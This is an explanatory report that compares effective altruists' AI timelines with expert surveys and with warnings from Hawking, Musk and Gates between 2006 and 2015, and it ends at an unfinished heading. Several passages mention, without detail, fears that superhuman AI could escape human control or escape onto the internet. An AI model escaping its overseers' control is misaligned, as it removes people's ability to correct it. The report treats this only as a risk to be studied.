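# Are effective altruists' AI timelines unusual? Expert surveys and public warnings, 2006 to 2026

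## What is being compared: timelines, worry about AI, and the groups involved

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a field of research whose members look for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Some have worked for many years on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and critics often say that these members expect human-level AI much sooner than other informed people do. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post on the movement's online forum, makes a version of this charge, arguing that the movement has strongly embraced optimism about AI's abilities and that a crash in AI investment would suggest this optimism was a mistake.

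A common reply is that effective altruists cannot be so unusual, because many people outside the movement also worry about AI. The physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates all warned about advanced AI, and thousands of people signed an open letter about it in 2015.

The charge is that people in and around EA expect advanced AI sooner than outside experts do. Surveys can test this, at least roughly. One reply is that effective altruists are not alone in taking the danger seriously. A list of famous people who have given warnings can support that reply, but we can't learn from it when they expected advanced AI unless their warnings included dates.

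### What a timeline is

An AI timeline is a person's or group's set of probabilities for when a stated level of AI will arrive. It can be written as a cumulative distribution, F(t), the probability that that level of AI has arrived by the end of year t. F never falls over time, but it need not reach 100%, because a forecaster may think that level of AI might never arrive. The median year is the first year in which F reaches 50%. The timeline of a forecaster who gives "never" a 60% chance has no median year, because F cannot exceed 40%.

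People usually quote only the median year, which can mislead. Suppose Anna and Ben both give an event a 10% chance of happening by 2036, but Anna reaches 50% in 2045 and Ben only in 2070. Suppose also that each spreads the probability evenly between 2036 and their median year.

| | By 2036 | By 2045 | By 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 50% | 85% |
| Ben | 10% | about 21% | 50% |

Anna's and Ben's median years are 25 years apart, but both give a one in ten chance that the event happens by 2036, so a government deciding what it must have ready by then would get the same forecast from either. They disagree about the years after that. Anna puts 40 percentage points into the nine years from 2036 to 2045, while Ben puts 40 points into 34 years. If 2036 passed without the event, Anna would give it a 44% chance of arriving in the next nine years (40 of the 90 points left), and Ben about 12%.

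Real forecasts have the same feature. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to lead EA's largest funder, summarized a survey of AI researchers in *Where AI forecasting stands today*, on the blog Cold Takes. He read the answers as giving roughly a 50% chance by 2060 and a 20% chance by 2036. The 20% figure makes the event sound less remote than the median does. A forecaster with a median of 2045 thinks the event is as likely as not to come later or never, so the median is not a prediction that it will happen in that year.

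The event matters as much as the year, and several terms compete to describe it.

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people across most intellectual work. Each survey defines it somewhat differently.
- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the surveys' term for machines that can do human work as well as people. AI Impacts, a research group that has run several large surveys of AI researchers, sets the bar higher: unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
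- Transformative AI, a term that EA funders use, is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in practically every field.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world and HLMI by what machines can do, so the two could arrive decades apart. Machines that automated only a few activities, such as designing computers and building robots, might transform the economy long before any machine could do every job. A funder who expects transformative AI in 2045 and a researcher who expects HLMI in 2060 may therefore hold the same view of the future. Even when the event is the same, the wording of the question can change people's answers by many years.

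### Worry and dates

Arguments about AI often fail to separate four claims: that advanced AI is possible, that it would be dangerous, that it is near, and that work on safety should start now. A person can hold some of these without the others. For example, a computer scientist in 2015 might give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2075, and also believe that machines smarter than their makers could escape control and that learning to prevent this will take fifty years of research. Work that began in 2015 would finish in 2065, only ten years before that date. She would have good reason to sign a letter calling for safety research at once, even though a survey would count her among people with late timelines.

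The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, publicly took a position of this kind. In *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015), MIRI called disaster from misaligned AI highly probable if nobody acted to avert it. It also rejected the idea that the case for its work rests on multiplying a tiny chance of catastrophe by enormous stakes. It was much vaguer about dates. It did not know when AI research would succeed, but thought success was possible in the next few decades and quite plausible within the century.

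The same separation appears in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They decline to name a year, and compare their position to that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who helped to warn the United States government about nuclear weapons in 1939. Szilard was right about the danger and about the need to begin work, even though he could not have told the government that the first bomb would be ready in six years.

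People can also change their minds about what to do without changing their timelines. In April 2022 a writer on a forum popular with AI safety researchers published *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). The writer soon withdrew the call for an alarm as rash, but stood by the probabilities for roughly human-level AI. Someone can also expect AGI soon without believing it is dangerous, such as an executive who expects it within three years and looks forward to it.

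Listeners often miss these distinctions. At a 2015 EA conference, the philosopher Nick Bostrom said that people had a "low" probability of making a difference to AI risk, and a journalist took him to mean that the risk itself was speculative. Bostrom later told MIRI he had meant that any one person in the audience was unlikely to be the one who averted a catastrophe, much as one volunteer is unlikely to decide a presidential election.

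A warning is good evidence about someone's timeline only if it includes a year, a range or a probability. Without one, it is still weak evidence, because few people would campaign about a machine they thought was a thousand years away. But two people with median estimates of 2040 and 2100 could sign the same warning.

### Effective altruism and the organisations around it

EA took shape at Oxford University. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now apply its ideas. They have paid for malaria nets, campaigned against factory farming, and worked on pandemic prevention and AI. The movement has no fixed membership, and by the introduction's definition, anyone who applies its principles is a participant. MIRI noted in 2015 that most effective altruists worked on something other than AI risk. "What EAs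 expect" therefore usually means what a minority of them expect, the people who work on AI or decide which AI projects to fund.

"EA-aligned" here describes people who belong to the effective altruism movement, take funding from it, or work closely with it and the AI safety groups around it. Four organisations come up repeatedly, and they fit the label to different degrees.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the main funder. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It became independent in June 2017 and changed its name on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) says that it began supporting AI safety in 2015 and that its total giving with Tuna and Moskovitz is over $4 billion.

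Its relation to EA is close, but neither side describes it simply. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Ben Smith of the news site Semafor reports that its founders and many of its early employees were sympathetic to the movement. In a March 2025 entry in *Ozzie Gooen's Quick takes*, Gooen, a forecasting researcher within EA, gave his impression that Open Philanthropy funded most EA activity but did not claim to be highly EA itself. Moskovitz replied that he found the community varied and "often specifically alien to me and my values".

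MIRI is older than the effective altruism movement, but its funding and personnel make it plainly EA-aligned. According to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and by July 2022 it had received more than $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, left in 2015 to do research for Open Philanthropy.

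Yudkowsky nevertheless calls himself an outsider. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* he argues that Open Philanthropy and the Oxford effective altruists went wrong by expecting AGI too late, whereas the usual complaint is that effective altruists expect it too soon. Some replies dispute this, citing much earlier dates that Oxford researchers gave in 2017. Whoever is right, the exchange is a reason not to speak of a single EA timeline.

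Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford, in 2005. It closed on 16 April 2024 (The Decoder, *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*). *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by FHI's long-time researcher Anders Sandberg, describes "substantial cross-pollination" with EA. The movement took up FHI's ideas about threats to human survival, and FHI took from the movement a way of choosing research topics. Toby Ord, one of the founders of EA, worked at FHI. FHI belongs on the EA-aligned side, although it too predates the movement.

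The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit that organised the 2015 open letter, is the hardest group to classify. It says in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that it is not an EA or longtermist organisation (longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority). It is funded by an endowment from the computer programmer Vitalik Buterin. But the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, which mentioned FLI's existing relationships with campus EA groups when explaining a grant. On that record, FLI has ties to the EA movement but is not part of it. The people who sign its letters are a separate matter, since a signature shows agreement with the text but is little evidence of ties to FLI.

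People also have reasons to play down their connection to EA. Gooen has heard several reports of candidates losing AI policy jobs because of past involvement in EA. According to Smith, Coefficient Giving has become a target for people in the AI industry who think safety fears are overblown, partly because of its link with the movement. So what people call themselves is a poor guide to their ties to EA, and money, jobs and collaborations are a better one.

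Some of the famous names also meet these tests. Musk sat on the AI panel at that 2015 EA conference with Bostrom, Soares and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher. Russell later founded a research centre at Berkeley with people whom *Effective altruism in depth* describes as inspired by EA. This doesn't make Musk or Russell an effective altruist, but both had heard the movement's arguments at first hand, so their agreement is less independent than a list of names suggests.

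### Which outsiders

"Outside experts" are AI researchers, other scientists and professional forecasters who were not selected for ties to EA or AI safety. The report also compares EA-aligned people with company leaders and the public. These groups have different knowledge and interests, so whether EA-aligned people look unusual can depend on which group they are compared with.

AI researchers know the technology best, and most of the survey evidence comes from them. In the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022, an expert was anyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Only 21% of the people approached responded in 2016 and 17% in 2022, according to *Through a Glass Darkly*, in the magazine Asterisk. Building AI systems is also a different skill from forecasting. Superforecasters have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, but mostly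 on questions that resolved within a few years, and few of them are AI specialists.

The leaders of AI companies see unreleased systems before anyone else does, but they also raise money on the promise of those systems. Their forecasts have been among the earliest. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as expecting AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and contrasts this with the later dates given by the average expert in a recent study. A person with a median forecast of 2032 would fall between Amodei and that expert.

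Scientists in other fields, such as Hawking, have no financial stake in AI but also no special knowledge of it. The public has the least information, and polls of it are better for measuring how widely a belief is held than for judging whether it is sound.

EA-aligned researchers wrote many of the questions in the expert surveys, though the respondents were outsiders. Sandberg credits FHI with pioneering the systematic survey of experts on the future of AI, and concludes from the results that there is little consensus and good reason to doubt that individual or pooled answers are accurate forecasts. The surveys still record what the field believed, so they can be used for a comparison with EA.

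Even for the earliest years, the comparison depends on which outsiders are chosen. Sandberg recalls that most mainstream thinkers then saw AI as advancing slowly, and that FHI was somewhat unusual in thinking it could transform the world in the not-too-distant future. This is an insider's memory, and "mainstream thinkers" is a broad group. AI specialists are a much narrower one, and some of them were giving their own dates in writing as early as 2006.

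## Before 2015: early expert surveys, and safety researchers who expected AI later than the experts did

In July 2006 researchers met at Dartmouth College for AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the summer project there that launched artificial intelligence as a field. One of its aims was to project where AI was going, according to *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Moor, 2006). The organisers polled the audience, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports some of the results. For one question, 123 people voted on the earliest date by which machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Fifty chose "more than 50 years", another 50 chose "never", and the remaining 23 thought it could happen by 2056.

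The wording may explain part of this. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, suggested in a May 2013 post for MIRI that some voters took "every aspect" to include consciousness, which many people doubt a machine could have. He suspected that far fewer would have said "never" if asked about machines replacing people in almost all jobs. His suspicion fits another result from the same day, when only 14% said people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, and 46% said they would within fifty years. The voters' expertise is also unclear. Müller, who was there, recalled many prominent researchers, including every living participant of the 1956 project, along with some graduate students. Muehlhauser thought many of the voters were college students.

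*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 people, 17 of them active AI researchers, at AGI-09, a March 2009 conference for people trying to build AGI. Their median estimates gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test (conversing well enough to pass as human) by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. For Nobel-quality research, the median estimate gave a 50% chance by 2045. AI Impacts cautions in *AGI-09 Survey* that people who go to such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about timing.

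In a magazine article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) wrote that their AGI-09 survey results broadly agreed with the AI@50 poll. That is hard to accept, because about four in five of that poll's voters had answered more than fifty years or never, while the AGI-09 median for the Turing test was 31 years away.

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 responses from FHI's January 2011 conference on machine intelligence, a response rate of about 41%. Sandberg and Bostrom asked when a machine would be able to substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median answers were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. These exclude two people who thought such a machine impossible and three who put the chance of one ever being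 built between 50% and 90%. The participants ranged from philosophers to roboticists, and most had already thought a good deal about the subject. Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey an informal poll of a self-selected group.

Muehlhauser distrusted most of this evidence. His 2013 post also covered email interviews by Alexander Kruel, in which 19 experts gave a median of 2035 for AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Muehlhauser thought that enthusiasts were over-represented in these samples and that a much older poll was more representative. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie had polled 67 British and American computer scientists, and their most common answer was more than fifty years.

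### Müller and Bostrom's survey

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford, tried to improve on earlier surveys by giving the same short questionnaire to four groups. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a lower bar than the one AI Impacts later used. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. For each of three probabilities, respondents picked the year by which HLMI would be that likely to exist, between 2012 and 5000, or ticked "never".

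| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences at Oxford in December 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
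| The 100 most-cited living AI researchers | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Each year in the table is the median among respondents who named a year. The AGI group gave 72 of the 170 replies, which helps explain why the pooled year for a 50% chance is 2040, while the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. The most-cited researchers' 2050 is the better number for a comparison with outside experts, although it comes from only 29 people.

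The medians also leave out everyone who ticked "never". This hardly matters at the 50% level, where only seven people did, but 28 did at the 90% level. Counting those 28 as later than any date would either leave the 90% median at 2075 or make it later.

People who dismissed the subject may have been less likely to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he wouldn't think of answering "such a biased questionnaire". To check for this bias, they picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by email. Three answered. The two from the most-cited group both expected HLMI earlier than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no sign of a bias towards early dates, but admitted that the sample was tiny. The check is even weaker than that, because the other 25 didn't answer and people like Dreyfus were probably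 among them.

### Did AGI and safety events give earlier dates?

The AGI group's median dates were earlier than those of the most-cited researchers, by two years for a 10% chance, ten years for a 50% chance and five years for a 90% chance. But the mean dates for a 50% chance were almost the same, 2073 in the AGI group and 2072 among the most-cited researchers, because a few very late answers pull a mean upwards. The vast majority of the AGI group did technical work, and only seven of its 111 members had come solely for the conference on AGI's impacts and risks, so the group was not a sample of safety researchers.

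FHI's 2011 conference was closer to a safety event. Respondents there gave a median 50% year of 2050, the same as the most-cited researchers, but their 90% year was 80 years later. The two polls give no sign that people around FHI expected AI sooner than the experts did. They don't show that those people expected it later either, because the conference poll's harder definition of AI may account for some of the 80-year gap.

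Müller and Bostrom's groups differed much more in how worried they were than in when they expected HLMI. On average, the AGI group gave HLMI a 24% chance of ending in existential catastrophe, compared with 8% among the most-cited researchers. The median AGI respondent also thought it 90% likely that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of HLMI, compared with 50% among the most-cited researchers.

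Public predictions offer another way to compare the groups, though the best-known attempt went wrong. Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Kaj Sotala of MIRI studied 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI, which MIRI's researchers had gathered from publications going back to 1950. Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala 2012) reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The two sets looked almost identical, and both resembled the predictions that had already failed. The paper also tested the popular joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. The joke did not hold up, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

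The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace of AI Impacts showed that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, and the label "expert authority" covered both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field. The table shows his percentages beside medians from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, which uses an edited version of the same data.

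| Forecaster | Median year, predictions since 2000 | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers expected human-level AI about 18 years sooner than other AI researchers, who expected it 50 years sooner than people outside the field. The data are limited, and people who think AI is close are more likely to publish a date. The gap between AGI researchers and their colleagues could mean that AGI researchers knew more about the problem, or that only optimists choose to work on AGI, and the predictions don't show which.

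One part of Armstrong and Sotala's case is unaffected by the error. Experts tend to judge well when they learn quickly whether they were right, as chess players do, and someone who predicts human-level AI in forty years gets no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala advised readers to be much less certain about any date for AI, early or late.

### Muehlhauser and Bostrom in 2013 and 2014

Muehlhauser took the same position in his 2013 post. Responding to several articles, including one in which the journalist Kevin Drum expected AI as smart as people by 2040, he wrote that forecasting AI was harder than many people thought. He considered it unreasonable to be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. By that standard, a forecast should put the probability of AI below 70% by 2043 and above 30% by 2113. Many forecasts meet both conditions,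 including the most-cited researchers' medians, read as a single forecast, and any forecast with a median in the 2090s.

Muehlhauser was more direct in December 2014, in an article for the World Economic Forum, *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. After summarizing the most-cited researchers' answers about when human-level AI would arrive, he wrote that he and Bostrom, the heads of MIRI and FHI, "both have later timelines for HLMI than AI scientists tend to have". He gave no year for himself or Bostrom, so the size of the difference is unknown.

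Bostrom had already disagreed with his own survey in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to bring AI risk to public attention. He wrote that the medians "do not have enough probability mass on later arrival dates". The pooled answers gave only a 10% chance that HLMI would not exist by 2075, and he thought 10% was too low even for 2100. His objection concerned the late end of the distribution, so someone could share the survey's 50% year and still agree with him. Without Muehlhauser's remark, it would be unclear whether Bostrom's median was late as well.

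Bostrom thought superintelligence was more likely to follow soon after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than the survey respondents did, and he gave more weight to extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. He used the surveys to support what he called a weak conclusion, that HLMI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later.

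### Why act early if AI is far away?

Muehlhauser did not think HLMI was likely within two decades, but he expected that making smarter-than-human AI safe would take several decades of research and coordination, as managing climate change does.

For example, suppose the most-cited researchers' medians are one forecast, with the probability spread evenly between the stated years. A thirty-year safety programme that started in 2014 would finish in 2044, and HLMI would have about a 41% chance of arriving by then. Starting ten years later would raise the chance of finishing too late to 58%. Even if Bostrom is right about the late dates, that gives no reason to delay the start, because moving some of the probability from the years after 2050 to after 2100 would leave the 41% unchanged.

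The weak point is the assumption that the work needs decades and can usefully begin so far ahead. Muehlhauser conceded some of this, writing that the technical problems might look less daunting after a few more decades of AI research, or that the world might cooperate once the danger was closer, as it did over the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. He compared the study of AI risk with climate science in 1975, when a few scientists had made an initial case but there was no consensus.

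### Safety researchers who expected it sooner

Others close to MIRI and FHI did not share these late timelines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, came out of an older tradition of predicting that AI would come soon. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 argument that superhuman AI was less than thirty years away, and a 1996 essay in which Yudkowsky made his own calculation. By 2009 he was vaguer, telling the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that it seemed obvious that AI would improve itself to superintelligence in the next one to ten decades. Aaronson agreed that this was possible in principle but thought a few thousand years was a more reasonable estimate.

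A range of one to ten decades is compatible with almost any median, but an online exchange from around 2013 gives a more specific estimate. Carl Shulman, a researcher at MIRI, put his median for loosely human-level AI near the end of the century, and a colleague gave the year as 2083. Yudkowsky had assumed that the institute's researchers roughly agreed about dates, and he was surprised. He did not think ninety more years was a reasonable median, and wrote that he would breathe "a huge sigh of relief" if he believed it.

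On the last day of 2011, Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind the year before, repeated a forecast for human-level AGI that he had held for some time. His distribution peaked at 2025 and had a mean of 2028, with a long tail of later years. That implies a median of about 2027, more than twenty years earlier than the most-cited researchers expected. Legg was trying to build AGI, so his forecast may be better evidence of what AGI researchers expected than of what people worried about AI expected. He has changed his date very little. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports nearly the same year, though for a less demanding standard, an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform.

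## What Hawking, Musk and Gates said in 2014 and 2015

Unlike Legg, Shulman and the people who answered Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, who were little known outside their field, Hawking, Musk and Gates were famous. Newspapers repeatedly quoted their fears about AI in 2014 and 2015. Reviewing 2015 for FLI in *The AI Wars*, Conn (2015) wrote that few AI researchers had been worried about safety when the year began, but that this changed quickly. The review covers the growing popularity of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an FLI conference in Puerto Rico, two open letters, and many articles quoting the three men and other well-known technologists.

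### Hawking

Hawking drew attention in May 2014 with *Stephen Hawking*, an article in The Independent that he signed with Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about superhuman AI, prompted the article. The four feared that machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design, and that people might be unable to control them. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They asked for more work on gaining the benefits and avoiding the risks, and said hardly anyone was doing such work outside four nonprofit institutes: FHI, MIRI, FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge.

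They gave no date for superhuman AI. The closest they came was a comparison with aliens who send a message that they will arrive in a few decades. Nobody would just reply that we'll leave the lights on, they wrote, yet this was "more or less what is happening with AI". They were arguing that people were neglecting the problem, and the comparison would work almost as well if the aliens were a century away, so it is weak evidence that they expected superhuman AI in a few decades.

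In December 2014 the BBC asked Hawking about his new communication software, which predicted his next word. His answer included his best-known sentence on AI, that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" (*Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*). He said it would redesign itself ever faster, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete. Again he gave no year. The report's only forecast came from Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who disagreed with Hawking and was betting that AI would be a force for good. Carpenter thought the necessary computing power and algorithms were a long way off, but still expected full AI within the next few decades.

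Hawking did give a date in May 2015, when he said at a Google conference near London that computers would overtake humans at some point within the next 100 years, as CIO's *Stephen Hawking warns computers will overtake humans within 100 years* (2015) and Salon's *Stephen Hawking is still terrified of artificial intelligence* (2015) both reported. That means by 2115, so he could have expected it in 2030 or in 2110. Hawking's word "will", taken literally, implies more confidence than Bostrom had, since Bostrom thought the chance that HLMI would still not exist in 2100 should be above 10%, but a single line in a speech probably shouldn't be read that closely.

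Hawking gave his most careful answers that October in a question session on Reddit, which Tegmark (2015) reprinted for FLI in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. Hawking wrote that the real risk was competence, not malice, just as someone in charge of a hydroelectric project floods an anthill without hating ants. A recent graduate in AI and cognitive science, who thought the field was nowhere near a machine that could threaten humanity, asked whether he was talking about current breakthroughs or about preparing early for the distant future. "The latter," Hawking replied. He said AI researchers had no consensus on how long human-level AI would take, and he told readers not to trust anyone who was sure that it would, or would not, arrive in their lifetime. He thought research should start at once because working out how to make AI beneficial might take decades. Muehlhauser, who had late timelines,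 had given the same reason for starting early.

Hawking repeated the hundred-year figure in *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published in 2018, seven months after his death, according to Business Insider. In the chapter *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* he wrote that if computers kept doubling their speed and memory every eighteen months, they were likely to overtake human intelligence in the next hundred years. A century of such doublings would multiply both by about 10<sup>20</sup>. "Likely" suggests a probability above 50% by 2118, which would put his median year before then, but the wording doesn't show whether it was closer to 2040 or 2110.

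### Musk

On 3 August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) also reproduces a second tweet, in which Musk hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but added that this was increasingly probable. (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main system.) Musk did not predict in either tweet when superintelligence would arrive.

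That October, Musk took questions at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), on the 24th according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). An audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI, and whether it was "even close to being ready for primetime". Musk didn't answer the second question, according to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*. He guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat, and compared its developers to a man who summons a demon because he is sure he can control it. He said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps both national and international. This went further than Hawking and his co-authors, who had asked for research.

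Musk gave one date, in a comment that became public by accident. It appeared on the website Edge in November 2014, below a piece featuring the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, and soon disappeared. SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* gives a long extract from a screenshot that a Reddit user had posted. Musk wrote that progress in AGI was close to exponential, and that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast it was. He put the "risk of something seriously dangerous happening" in "the five year timeframe", or ten years at most. He added that the leading AI companies recognised the danger but believed they could control digital superintelligences and keep bad ones from escaping onto the internet. Whether they could, he wrote, remained to be seen.

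Some people doubted the screenshot, and one participant in the online forum discussion *Musk on AGI Timeframes* pointed out that such an image would be easy to fake. According to IBTimes' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*, Musk's spokespeople confirmed that the words were his but said that he had meant to email them to Edge's founder, John Brockman, not to publish them.

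The forum's title treats the comment as a forecast of AGI, which is more than Musk wrote. He said that something seriously dangerous might happen by late 2019, or by late 2024 at the latest. An AI system could do serious damage without being able to do most human work, and "risk" doesn't specify a probability, so he could have written the same sentence if he gave disaster a 5% chance by 2024. Still, Musk said he didn't mean narrow AI, and the comment strongly suggests that he expected very powerful systems within about ten years. The Daily Mail went much further, with a headline about robots that could kill us all in five years.

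Musk's evidence was what he knew as an investor in DeepMind. Its co-founder, Legg, had already published a forecast that implied a median of about 2027, so Musk may have heard early dates there. But the latest date Musk gave was about three years before Legg's median.

### Gates

Gates made his remark about Kurzweil before his warnings, on 28 May 2013, according to Emerj's *All Bill Gates' Artificial Intelligence Quotes*. He was appearing on *Q&A*, a discussion programme on the Australian channel ABC, when an audience member asked whether AI would ever surpass the human mind and how people would handle it. Gates answered that machines would take a long time to match the judgement people exercise in many different areas, "at least five times as long as Ray Kurzweil says". He thought the problem was solvable, but that the world had to deal with climate change and other troubles first.

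Kurzweil's date for human-level AI was 2029, then 16 years away. Five times that is 80 years, so Gates's remark implies 2093 at the earliest, though he was speaking off the cuff and the exact year means little. If he was thinking of Kurzweil's other well-known date, 2045 for the singularity (a period of runaway technological change), the same calculation gives 2173. Even 2093 is 43 years later than the median estimate of the most-cited AI researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey, which was under way around the time he spoke.

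By January 2015 Gates was more worried. The forum post *Bill Gates* reproduces the exchange about AI from an interview with him that the journalist Steven Levy published on the 21st. Gates described two threats. The first was that AI might replace workers too quickly. He did not expect this to be a dramatic problem within ten years but thought it could become one in 20 to 30. The second, in the longer term, was that strong AI might control resources and have goals that conflicted with people's. He said both threats deserved study, but he opposed stopping or slowing work on AI. He still placed himself closer to Musk and the computer scientist Bill Joy than to Google, which one commenter found odd because Joy had argued in 2000 for halting some kinds of research.

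A week later, someone on Reddit asked Gates how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. He replied that he was "in the camp that is concerned", according to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. He said machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, but "a few decades after that" they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He agreed with Musk and didn't understand why some people were not worried.

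In the same session, Gates predicted that within ten years computers would be very good at vision, speech and translation, and robots would be able to pick fruit and move hospital patients (Design News, 2015). If machines start doing many jobs in 2025, and "a few decades" means 20 to 40 years, superintelligence becomes a concern roughly between 2045 and 2065. If they start in 2045, the late end of what he told Levy about job losses, the range is 2065 to 2085. Both ranges end before 2093, so his timeline may have shortened since 2013. But a machine could become a concern before it matched human judgement, in which case the two answers would not conflict.

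In March 2015, on a panel with Musk at the Boao Forum in China, Gates said that a machine would reach "a superhuman level almost as soon as" someone put a general learning algorithm into silicon. This describes how fast the last step would be but doesn't indicate when anyone would find the algorithm. According to Emerj, Gates thought in January 2016 that the danger deserved attention even if it was not pressing.

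### One early date among three warnings

| Person | Worry | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hawking | AI could escape human control and end the human race | None in 2014; within 100 years (2015 speech); "likely" within 100 years (2018 book) |
| Musk | AI is probably humanity's biggest existential threat | None in public; "something seriously dangerous" within five to ten years (email, 2014) |
| Gates | AI could take jobs too quickly, and superintelligence could later have goals that conflict with people's | 2093 or later for human-level AI (2013); a concern "a few decades" after machines do many jobs (2015) |

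Only Musk gave an early date, in a private email about danger. The latest year he allowed, 2024, is also the year by which the median respondent among the most-cited researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance. Hawking's hundred years is compatible with almost any answer to Müller and Bostrom's survey, and Gates's 2093 would have been a late answer. At most one of the three statements therefore supports the claim that outsiders shared an expectation of AGI by 2030.

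Musk's date was also far earlier than the estimates circulating at CSER, which he advised. Hebden (2015) reported in *Playing with Technological Dominoes* that CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was struck by how much the top experts disagreed. Some leading developers expected human-level AI in 30 to 40 years, and others thought it would take up to 300 years.

### Ties to Bostrom's book and the safety institutes

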